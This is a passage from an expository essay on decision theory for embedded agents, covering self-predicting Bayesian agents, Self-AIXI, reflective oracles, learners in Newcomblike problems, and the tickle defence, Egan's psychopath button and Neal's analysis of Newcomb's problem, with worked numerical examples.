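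They suggest that the answer looks easy to us because we see the problem from outside. When we describe the two bills and ask how various agents would do, we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, so we can imagine putting a different agent in its place. We can see that the payoff depends on which agent we put there. The agent is inside the world and can't observe that dependence, since it will only ever take one of the bills.

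If they are right, limiting an agent's self-knowledge leaves the underlying problem unsolved. The chicken rule stops the agent from proving that it won't take the $10, but it doesn't give the agent a way to work out what taking the $10 would lead to. At the troll's bridge, an agent that follows the rule is still wrong about what crossing would lead to. Benson-Tilsen is somewhat more sympathetic to the rule. He regards his result as small evidence that logically omniscient agents may have to cripple their own self-knowledge, and therefore as a reason to develop theories of reasoners that aren't logically omniscient.

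## The view that an agent can learn a model of itself

The chicken rule stops a program from proving what it will do, but people rarely learn about themselves through proofs. The diner expects to order white wine again because she has seen herself order it on forty visits. Some researchers think an artificial agent could learn about itself in much the same way, by treating its own acts as among the events it tries to predict.

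In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposed a framework for AI systems that model themselves, partly so that such a system could evaluate increases in its computing resources and keep other agents from predicting it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) present a much fuller theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Most of them work at Google, and they include Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI.

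### Beliefs about whole universes

A standard Bayesian learner has beliefs about its environment, which receives an act and returns an observation and a reward. The learner's own acts come from outside this model, just as Alexei's button presses come from outside his video game. Meulemans and colleagues call such a learner decoupled. Their embedded Bayesian agent instead has beliefs about *universes*. Each universe is a rule that gives a probability to every possible sequence of acts and observations, so the agent can use it to predict its own acts as well as what will happen to it. A universe may also contain other agents who are trying to predict this one.

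The agent starts with a list of universes and a prior weight for each. Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next act, and e what it perceives afterwards, including any reward. For a universe λ, w(λ | h) is the weight the agent gives it after history h, and λ(a | h) is the probability of act a in that universe. The agent's overall predictions are weighted averages over all the universes on its list:

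Self-model: ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h)

Environment model: ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

The self-model contains the agent's act credences. The environment model contains its expectations about what each act would be followed by. The agent revises its weights twice in every round, once when it has acted and once when it has seen the result:

After acting: w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

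After perceiving: w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

Both lines apply Bayes' theorem. A decoupled agent uses only the second update to revise its beliefs about the environment, because it learns about the world only from what it perceives. The embedded agent also treats its own act as evidence about which universe it is in, and so as evidence about everything else in that universe.

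When the agent plans, it performs the first update hypothetically. For each available act, it works out which universes would remain likely if it took that act, and how much reward it could then expect. This is EDT extended to a series of choices.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The difference between the two kinds of agent is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the other player's choice replaces the contents of the box. Suppose the agent's payoffs are as follows.

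| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose also that the agent has only three universes on its list. In one, both players cooperate. In another, both defect. In the last, each tosses a fair coin independently of the other. The agent's weights depend on its own act in this way:

| Universe | Prior weight | Weight if the agent cooperates | Weight if the agent defects |
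|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Independent coins | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The agent's self-model gives cooperation a probability of 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.5. If it cooperates, it can rule out the universe where both defect, and its probability that the twin also cooperates rises to 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.95. By the same arithmetic, if it defects, it is 95% confident that the twin defects too. Its expected payoffs are:

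Cooperating: 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85

Defecting: 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2

So it cooperates. An agent that doesn't update on its own act keeps the prior weights, which give the twin a 50% chance of cooperating whatever the agent does. This agent defects, because defecting is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 and cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

Replacing "the twin cooperates" with "the opaque box is full" in the same universes produces the familiar disagreement in Newcomb's problem. With the update, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. Without it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

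The agent's act doesn't influence the twin's in any of these universes. The link between the two acts exists only in the agent's beliefs, because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues think agents often have good reason for such beliefs. Two AI systems may be copies of one base model, two animals may share genes, and two unrelated designers may find similar solutions to a similar problem. The researchers also appeal to Occam's razor, since a universe with two copies of one agent takes less information to describe than a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

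The advantage disappears if the agent instead assumes that its policy and its surroundings are independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent with such a prior behaves exactly like a decoupled one. In the example, the agent would expect a 50% chance that the twin cooperates, whichever act the agent chose, so the agent would defect.

### The grain of uncertainty

The update after acting divides by ρ(a | h), the probability that the self-model gives to the act, so the 0/0 problem arises if that probability is 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require what they call a grain of uncertainty, which means that the agent gives positive probability to every finite history and every act that could follow it. An agent meets this requirement if its list includes at least one universe in which everything happens at random, such as the universe with the coins in the example.

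The condition guarantees that each act has a value, but not that the value is sensible. Suppose the agent drops the universe where both cooperate, and gives probability 0.90 to the universe where both defect and 0.10 to the one with the coins. If it cooperates, it must be in the universe with the coins, where the twin has an even chance of cooperating, so cooperating is worth 1.5. If it defects, the twin has about a 2.6% chance of cooperating, so defecting is worth about 1.11. The agent cooperates again, but only because cooperating would be evidence that it is in the better universe, the one with the coins, where defecting would have been worth 3.

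This resembles Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example, but here the bad reasoning has a good result. The twin runs the same program, so both cooperate and each gets 3. Yet the calculation leaves out the fact that the agent and its twin reason alike.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies a related agent that also never gives probability 0 to a finite history. Wyeth points out that this agent can't divide by zero even if it reads its own source code. He leaves open what happens when it becomes so sure of its next act that the alternatives have probabilities very close to 0, and he thinks nobody has yet stated that problem precisely.

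### What the agent learns in the long run

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that their agent can learn to predict itself accurately. The proof requires a "grain of truth", which means the agent's prior gives positive probability to the universe it is in, including the agent itself. Formally, there must be a constant C > 0 such that the agent's probability for any finite history is at least C times the history's true probability. Then, with probability 1, the agent's predictions of all future acts and observations converge to the true probabilities.

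The result applies a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. It doesn't require the world to be stable or repetitive. The universe may contain other agents who are also learning, and the agent will learn to predict how they change. If the true universe has a prior weight of w, the agent's total expected prediction error, on a standard measure, is at most −log w, however long the agent lives. For a prior weight of one in a thousand, this limit is about 6.9 with natural logarithms.

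Meulemans and colleagues illustrate the process with two identical agents who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Their payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents don't know that they are copies. Each gives prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same large set of policies. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

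Each round provides some evidence, because copies always act alike and independent players sometimes don't. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the stock would have defected in every round so far against an opponent who also defected. After a run of joint defections, the agent's probability that it faces a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

Suppose α is 0.3 and, weighted by probability, half of the stock defects in the first round and 40% defects in both of the first two rounds. The agent's probability that it faces a copy starts at 0.30, rises to 0.46 after one joint defection, and reaches 0.52 after two, so both agents defect twice and then cooperate forever. If α is 0.1 and a quarter of the stock always defects, the probability never rises above 0.31, and both agents defect forever.

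The agents end up predicting themselves correctly in both cases, so accurate self-knowledge doesn't ensure a good outcome. The example also shows that an agent's prior affects what it is trying to predict, unlike a weather forecaster's, because the agent uses its prior to choose. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that changing the agent's prior or its method of planning also changes the universe it has to learn about.

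Convergence also does not ensure that the agent is right about acts it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues describe this problem for decoupled agents, drawing on work by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. An agent may believe that any departure from its usual policy would have a terrible result. It therefore never departs from the policy and never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. An embedded agent could have the same problem. Like the program that always takes the $5, it would predict its own actions correctly while misjudging what it would have got by acting differently.

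### Fitting the agent into its own hypotheses

The grain-of-truth condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might be following. Player 1's best reply to her beliefs about Player 2 may not be on Player 2's list. Player 2 can add it, but then his beliefs change and so does his best reply, which may not be on Player 1's list. If she adds it, her best reply changes, and so on. They need lists that already contain the best replies to beliefs based on those lists.

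AIXI has this problem in an acute form. Since no computer can run AIXI, an environment that contains another AIXI isn't among its hypotheses.

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around the difficulty in 2015 with reflective oracles. The halting oracle in Slepnev's agent answers questions about ordinary programs, but it can't reliably answer them about programs that consult the oracle itself. A reflective oracle can take questions about programs that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number q. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly q.

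The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the borderline case in which the oracle may answer at random.

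An agent can use such an oracle to choose. To compare two acts, it queries the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with a probability above one half exactly when the first act has the higher expected value. The answer is definite if one act is better, but if the acts tie, the answer may be random, and so the agent's choice is too. Because the agent is then a program that uses the oracle, it can take every such program as a hypothesis, and its hypotheses will include worlds that contain the agent.

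Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually converge to each of the oracle's answers, but in general nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Meulemans and colleagues extend the method to embedded agents and develop an alternative they call a reflective universal inductor. These constructions prove that an agent can have consistent beliefs about a world that contains itself, but they don't provide a program that anyone could run to get the answers.

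*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the grain-of-truth assumption implausible for real machines. The world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so no manageable list of hypotheses will include a complete description of the world. When none of the hypotheses is true, a Bayesian agent may become confident in a false one. This is a serious objection to relying on the convergence theorem in practice, though an inexact self-model could still be useful.

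### Self-AIXI and the use of a self-model in planning

AIXI chooses by planning its entire future, and it assumes that it will carry out the plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its later acts instead. Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its environment and about which policy it is following. At each step, it calculates the reward it could expect from each act if it then behaved as its self-model predicts, and it takes the act with the highest expected reward.

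*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this with ordinary human planning, in which we make plans without knowing which strategy we will ultimately follow. The paper uses reflective oracles to give Self-AIXI the grain of truth it needs.

Meulemans and colleagues define a version of their own agent that plans in this way. Its self-model can learn that the agent keeps choosing somewhat better acts than its earlier habits would suggest, and so predict further improvements. If the agent plans k steps ahead and its self-model learns to predict the results of that planning, planning k steps on top of those predictions is like planning 2k steps ahead. Under some extra assumptions, the agent eventually does as well as one that plans its whole future.

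Catt and colleagues claimed to prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. Wyeth finds two gaps in the proof. First, the proof requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among its hypotheses, but the paper gives no example where it is. Reflective oracles can fill this gap. Second, the proof depends on a technical assumption about actions the agent doesn't take, which Wyeth thinks practically assumes the conclusion.

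He explains the second gap with a story about an agent on an island. The agent wants to reach the next island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and drowning is worth −100. If the agent's self-model gives a 20% probability to sinking, jumping in is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The agent therefore stays and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned the jump and the swim together would jump.

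*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also criticizes the assumptions in the original proof and proposes adding random exploration to Self-AIXI. The agent would then sometimes jump in by chance and gather evidence about what it does next. Wyeth offered his own theorem that the agent does nearly as well as possible if it trusts itself enough, but he has since marked it as broken.

Self-doubt can protect an agent, though it looks foolish in the islander's case. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms corrupts its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, because each time it would plan to behave properly. An agent that learns to predict its own acts can discover that its plans fail there, and stay out. Wyeth concludes that there is a trade-off between trusting one's plans and being able to learn that they go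 wrong.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so Meulemans and colleagues classify it as decoupled. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it would learn nothing about its twin from its own act. Wyeth thinks decoupled and coupled agents differ less than they appear to. If both use reflective oracles and consider every program that can consult them, the probabilities they assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded. The constant factor can still make a large difference in the first round, though it matters little after a million.

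### What logical inductors learn about themselves

The agents above learn from the acts and observations in their history. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues learn about the results of computations, including their own. A logical inductor gives each sentence of arithmetic a probability, which serves as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader using a reasonably fast program could make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

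Since the inductor is a program, claims about its prices are also sentences of arithmetic, such as "on day 1,000, the price of this sentence about primes will be between 0.6 and 0.7". If the inductor kept misjudging such sentences, a trader could profit from its mistakes without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor therefore learns, over time, what its own probabilities are.

The inductor's predictions remain uncertain in borderline cases, much as a reflective oracle's do. For example, a sentence might amount to "my price today is below 0.5". Its ticket is worth $1 if the price is below 0.5, since the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price converges to 0.5. The inductor can then predict that its price is very close to 0.5, but not which side it is on.

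This is self-knowledge about beliefs, but a program that uses a logical inductor to choose can also use it to estimate the probability of sentences such as "my program will output *one box* on day 1,000". Over a long series of similar choices, the inductor's predictions should become hard to exploit. Like the convergence theorem for embedded agents, these results concern the long run and guarantee nothing about a particular day. They also don't specify how the program should use its predictions.

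### Whether the self-model affects the choice

These agents plainly have act credences, which counts against the view that a deliberating agent couldn't have them. It is less clear that the credences play any role in the agent's choice. Meulemans and colleagues remark that an embedded agent that fully optimizes ignores its self-model when it plans. It replaces the self-model with the policy it is evaluating and compares policies using only the environment model. Spohn said much the same about people. Self-AIXI does use its self-model, but only to predict what it will do after the present choice, and Levi always allowed predictions of that kind.

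The self-model can therefore be badly wrong about the act the agent is about to choose. Suppose that in the twin prisoner's dilemma the agent gives a probability of only 0.10 to the universe where both cooperate, 0.80 to the universe where both defect, and 0.10 to the coins. Its self-model then gives an 85% probability to defecting. But conditional on cooperating, the agent is 83% confident that its twin cooperates too. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with about 1.12 for defecting, so the agent cooperates.

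With enough rounds and a grain of truth in its prior, the agent would learn to expect cooperation. But a person usually faces Newcomb's problem only once. The convergence theorem doesn't show how well she can predict that single choice, and the limit on total error is loose enough to allow a large mistake the first time. Her beliefs about the choice depend mainly on her prior and on what she has learned about herself in other situations.

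Learning a self-model doesn't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT either. The same three universes support cooperating if the agent updates on its act and defecting if it doesn't. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential method partly because it allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, but this will persuade only someone who already thinks that cooperating with one's twin is rational. Their other reason is engineering convenience, since current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent an act as an intervention from outside. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that a different definition of an act's value would turn Self-AIXI into a causal decision theorist that plans one step at a time, so either theory can use a self-model.

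### Learners without a self-model

Many artificial agents learn to act without predicting themselves. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates the reward that follows each act, adjusts its estimates as rewards come in, and increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied how such learners behave when the world responds to their policy as well as to their acts. They call these situations Newcomblike decision processes.

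Their everyday example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so this experiment may well favour careful driving. If its makers then deploy a fleet of careful cars, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut in front of them. Careful driving takes longer than it did in the experiment and loses some of its safety benefit.

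In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not the outcome of the learner's random choices. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5.

Taking one box: 10p

Taking both boxes: 5 + 10p

Average reward of the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

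The best policy is always to take one box, which brings 10. But at any given p, the learner will find that two boxes bring 5 more than one. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate, and it comes to take only the acts with the highest estimates, it can settle only on ratifiable policies. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which brings 5. A learner that stops exploring early could get stuck on one-boxing and do better, because it would never find out that two boxes bring more at any given p.

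Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. A learner that always takes the act with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional exploration, can't follow that policy, so it can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts in which even a learner that mixes its acts more gradually can't converge, because it moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

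A self-model wouldn't obviously help these learners. An embedded agent that kept exploring at random would also learn, correctly, that given its policy, the box is equally likely to be full whichever act it takes. It would then value two-boxing at 5 more than one-boxing, for the same reason the simple learner does.

Aryal and colleagues avoid the result by having an agent compare whole policies. Their infra-Bayesian agent evaluates each policy by its worst expected outcome across the possibilities to which the agent can't assign probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, it works out how the predictor would respond to each policy. With $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one, one-boxing is better by Neal's calculation when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent takes one box in those cases. However, the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance,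 so it had nothing to learn about the predictor or itself.

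## Whether an agent can know its decision type before it acts

An agent that has learned to predict itself may know that it is a one-boxer before it faces Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied on the same fact, the agent can work out what the opaque box holds before it chooses, and EDT and CDT then imply the same choice. Some defenders of EDT have argued that every rational agent is in roughly this position, so the two theories don't conflict in Newcomb's problem.

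### A model with two types

Suppose half of all agents are disposed to one-box and half to two-box, and 95% of each type act as disposed. The predictor detects types perfectly but can't foresee which agents will act against their disposition. It fills the opaque box for every agent disposed to one-box and leaves it empty for every agent disposed to two-box.

An agent that doesn't know its type can treat its act as evidence. Out of 1,000 agents, 475 one-boxers and 25 two-boxers take one box, so 95% of the agents who take one box find it full. By the same count, 95% of the agents who take both boxes find the opaque one empty. EDT therefore assigns these values:

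One-boxing: 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $0 = $950,000

Two-boxing: 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

If the agent knows its type, the same theory recommends the opposite.

| What the agent knows | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| It is a one-boxer, so the opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| It is a two-boxer, so the opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is now better by $1,000 whichever type the agent is. Its type *screens off* its act from the prediction, so once the agent knows its type, its act gives it no further evidence about the prediction.

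However, the agent has to be almost certain of its type. If t is its credence that it is a one-boxer, then

P(full | takes one box) = 0.95t / (0.95t + 0.05(1 − t))

P(full | takes both) = 0.05t / (0.05t + 0.95(1 − t))

| Credence that it is a one-boxer | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 0.99 | $999,469 | $839,983 |
| 0.9999 | $999,995 | $999,103 |
| 0.99999 | $999,999 | $1,000,810 |

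According to EDT, an agent that is 99% sure it is a one-boxer still does much better by taking one box. Two-boxers are nineteen times as likely as one-boxers to take both boxes, so taking both would make the agent much less sure of its type. EDT recommends two-boxing only if the agent thinks the chance that it is wrong about its type is less than about 1 in 19,000, so a rough idea of its own character is not enough.

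### The tickle defence

Philosophers first discussed this kind of self-knowledge when considering medical examples. In the best known, Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it doesn't cause cancer, but that a certain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Neal takes the example from Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, and knows of nobody who thinks Susan should abstain. Yet EDT seems to imply that she should, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

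According to the "tickle defence", EDT doesn't imply that Susan should abstain. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", and Susan can feel whether she has it before she decides. If she does, she already has evidence of the lesion, and her choice will give her no more evidence either way, so she may as well smoke. The craving screens off her act from the lesion, just as a known type screens off the choice of boxes from the forecast.

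Neal finds this "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people reach their verdict by thinking about causes, and that the tickle defence is an attempt to remove causes from the reasoning afterwards. Ahmed argues that if Susan can detect the tickle, her case can't help us choose between EDT and CDT, because the two theories agree about it.

Ellery Eells generalized the defence in a 1982 book. A lesion need not produce a noticeable craving, and a predictor may have detected something much subtler. Eells argued that a rational agent still has the relevant evidence in such cases.

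1. A common cause, such as a lesion, can affect what a rational agent does only by affecting her beliefs and desires.
2. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
3. Given those beliefs and desires, the rational act is the same whether or not the common cause is present.
4. So once she has taken her beliefs and desires into account, her act is no further evidence of the common cause.

This became known as the "metatickle" defence, because the evidence is a belief about her own beliefs and desires, not necessarily a feeling. Sjölander's causal model of the smoking case leads to a similar result. If the lesion affects neither which decision theory people follow nor what they believe about the world, it can't affect whether a follower of EDT or CDT smokes. It can then affect smoking only among people who follow neither theory.

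In Newcomb's problem, Eells's argument leads a follower of EDT to take both boxes. The argument defends EDT against the charge that it gives bad advice in the smoking case, but taking both boxes means giving up the million that attracts many people to EDT.

The argument also requires an unusual degree of self-knowledge. The agent must know her beliefs and desires completely but not yet have worked out what they lead her to do, because if she were certain of her act, EDT could not assign a value to the alternative. Later defenders have tried to assume less by having the agent acquire this knowledge gradually as she deliberates, as in Skyrms's deliberation dynamics.

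### Objections to the defence

Real people often don't know their own motives. Someone may believe that she wants to smoke because it relaxes her, when she actually wants to please a friend. The predictor may also have used something that the agent can't detect by introspection, such as brain volume or a gene variant. Eells can reply that he is describing an ideally rational agent, but then his argument doesn't tell ordinary participants what EDT recommends to them. In the type model, they would have to know themselves extremely well before EDT recommended anything new.

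Another objection is that the common cause might affect how an agent decides without affecting her beliefs and desires. Nozick considered this possibility in 1969. Ahmed thinks it absurd in the smoking case, because a lesion that causes smoking must also cause it among people who have never heard that smokers tend to get cancer. EDT and CDT agree about what those people should do, so the lesion can't work by making people prefer one theory to the other.

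Neal answers with a story in which everyone once mistakenly believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. Everyone wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some didn't. Later research found that the correlation had become real, that smoking still didn't cause cancer, and that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires. The only explanation left is that some common cause, such as a lesion, leads people to use a rule like CDT and also gives them cancer. Susan would then learn nothing from her craving, because everyone has it.

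Eells answered stories like this by arguing that a common cause can't change which rule a rational agent uses, since rationality determines the rule. Neal replies that this works only if everyone involved has correctly worked out which decision theory is right, and many people obviously haven't, given the long debate over Newcomb's problem. Neal's reply seems decisive for any realistic group of participants. It also defeats step 1 of the metatickle argument, since thoughtful, well-informed people can still use different rules.

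A defender of EDT might say that people can know which rule they use. Someone who has followed EDT for twenty years may be as sure of that as of anything about herself. But if she infers that she is a one-boxer and that the opaque box must therefore be full, EDT tells her to take both boxes, and she does. If everyone like her reasons this way, they are all two-boxers, and a competent predictor will have left their opaque boxes empty.

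"One-boxer" can mean two things. It may mean someone who takes one box in this very problem, with everything she will know when she chooses. Anyone who learns that she is a one-boxer in this sense and then takes both boxes was either one of the 5% of exceptions or not a one-boxer. It may instead mean someone with a gene or brain structure that is correlated with taking one box among people who don't know they have it. She can learn this about herself and take both boxes without contradiction, and she will find a million in the opaque box. But the 95% figure describes people who lacked her information, so she can no longer use it to estimate how likely she is to take one box. The type model supports the tickle defence only if "one-boxer" has the second meaning and few participants know their type. If most of them knew, the predictor's data about them would change.

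The defence is weakest against a predictor that models the agent's whole deliberation. Suppose a woman notices while deliberating that she leans towards one box, and knows that 80% of people with that leaning end up taking one. If the predictor looked only for the leaning, she already has all its evidence. But suppose it modelled her reasoning to the end and, among people with her leaning, is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Her leaning then makes it likely that the box is full, but if she takes both boxes, there is still a 99% chance that it is empty. EDT again values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

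Ahmed argues similarly about a prisoner's dilemma in which both players share a "chancy mechanism of deliberation". If a player knows only her initial beliefs and desires, or her inclination at some later stage, that knowledge doesn't screen off her act from her partner's. She would also need to know which option those states eventually lead to, and she can find that out only by deciding. Neal thinks it odd that Ahmed accepts this kind of common cause here after ruling it out for smokers.

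### Egan's Psychopath Button

Eells's argument has a further gap. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) grants, for the sake of argument, that ideal deliberation would always remove any non-causal link between act and circumstance. EDT and CDT would then agree, but they might agree on the wrong act. This can't happen in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better by $1,000 however likely the box is to be full. In problems where neither act is better in every circumstance, the agent's choice depends on her final credences. Deliberation may leave her with credences that favour the wrong act, as in the paper's example of someone who badly wants some popcorn.

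Andy Egan's 2007 paper, the source of the shooting example, also contains a better-known problem of this kind. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, and fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, and that refraining is worth 0. Pressing can't make him a psychopath, so CDT uses his present credence c that he is one:

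Pressing: 10 × (1 − c) − 90 × c = 10 − 100c

Under CDT, he should therefore press whenever c is below 0.1. If he thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, pressing has an expected value of 5.

But pressing is itself evidence that he is a psychopath. Suppose that 95% of psychopaths would press the button and only 1% of other people would. If 5% of people are psychopaths, then the probability that someone who presses is one is

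(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0475 / 0.057, or about 0.83

Under EDT, the value of pressing is 10 − 83.3, or about −73, so Paul should refrain. Egan thinks this is plainly the right advice and that CDT is therefore mistaken. Paul's difficulty comes from not knowing his type. Under both theories, he should press if he knows he isn't a psychopath and refrain if he knows he is.

One reply from causal decision theorists is that CDT's advice to press applies only to the beliefs Paul has before he leans either way. Once he finds himself about to press, he has new evidence. If it raises his credence above 0.1, he should stop, according to CDT. Armendt accepts such changes of advice, both here and in Death in Damascus.

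Joyce would have Paul, like the man in Damascus, wait to act until his credences about what he will do settle. With the figures above, they reach equilibrium when he is about 12% confident that he will press, assuming that the probability of his being a psychopath given each act stays fixed. He is then exactly 10% confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing and refraining are both worth 0.

On this reply, CDT no longer tells Paul to press, but it still permits him to, although pressing kills five out of six people who do it. Someone who shares Egan's intuition will want a theory that forbids pressing. A causal decision theorist may answer that the intuition confuses a bad sign with a bad effect, as in the smoking case. But Paul is in a worse position than Susan, because smoking doesn't harm her even if she has the lesion, whereas pressing the button kills him if he is a psychopath.

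Both causal replies rely on something like a tickle. Paul has to notice his willingness to press, and take it as evidence about himself, before he presses. If psychopathy affected his choice only at the last moment, and not his earlier inclinations, his credence that he is a psychopath would stay at 5% and pressing would still be rational according to CDT. CDT therefore depends on early self-knowledge here as much as EDT does in the smoking case.

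Egan's cases also leave a dilemma, since people who reject CDT because of the button may reject EDT because of Newcomb's problem. *Egan and Agents* proposes keeping EDT but adding a test for situations in which it would mislead the agent. Newcomb's problem meets the test, so the agent replaces her real conditional probabilities with fictional ones, on which the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever act she takes. Two-boxing then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, as it would if she knew her type. She gets the same advice without having to learn her type, but a committed one-boxer will see no reason to replace the probabilities.

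### What Neal's participants know

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal asks what a participant could realistically know about herself and the predictor. By his definition, she faces Newcomb's problem only if nothing she knows changes her probability that the forecast is right, given her act. This condition covers felt inclinations, headaches, remembered arguments and everything she knows about the predictor's method.

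The predictor he has in mind sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, and estimates how often each category takes one box, using no future technology. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it will be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 14% of the larger one, it will be right for about 77% of each group.

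A participant who knows too much about this method can spoil the problem. Neal discusses a story by other philosophers about a game show whose oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Her choice is sensible even by the standards of EDT, though the story is meant to make her look foolish. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes and that the oracle asked her nothing else, so she can infer before she chooses that the opaque box is empty.

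The result is different if she doesn't know her category, which is likely if the predictor uses brain scans or genes. Her act is then evidence about which category she belongs to, and she should trust the predictor's general accuracy. If she knows her category but has no idea how people in it choose, she can treat her own act as a sample of one. Neal calculates that if the categories are equally large and she has no reason to distinguish between them, a predictor with 70% accuracy is still 70% likely to be right about her.

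Every participant also knows things about herself that the predictor doesn't, which complicates this. She might conclude that the predictor's overall accuracy doesn't apply to her because she had an unusual religious upbringing, or has just thought of a clever new argument for taking both boxes. Neal works through examples in which the predictor knows one fact about the participant and she knows another. If the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, a participant with a private trait that only one person in five has should think the predictor 56% likely to be right about her. If half of all people have the trait, the figure remains 70%.

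Neal treats large departures from the general figure as violations of his condition, but they don't necessarily change what EDT recommends. At 56% accuracy, one-boxing is worth about $562,000 and two-boxing about $439,000. In one of his most lopsided examples, the predictor is 77% likely to be right if the participant takes one box and only 29% likely to be right if she takes both. EDT still recommends one-boxing, which is worth about $769,000, compared with $714,000 for two-boxing. A follower of EDT should change her mind only if her private knowledge tells her a great deal about the forecast, which fits the type model, since that model requires near certainty.

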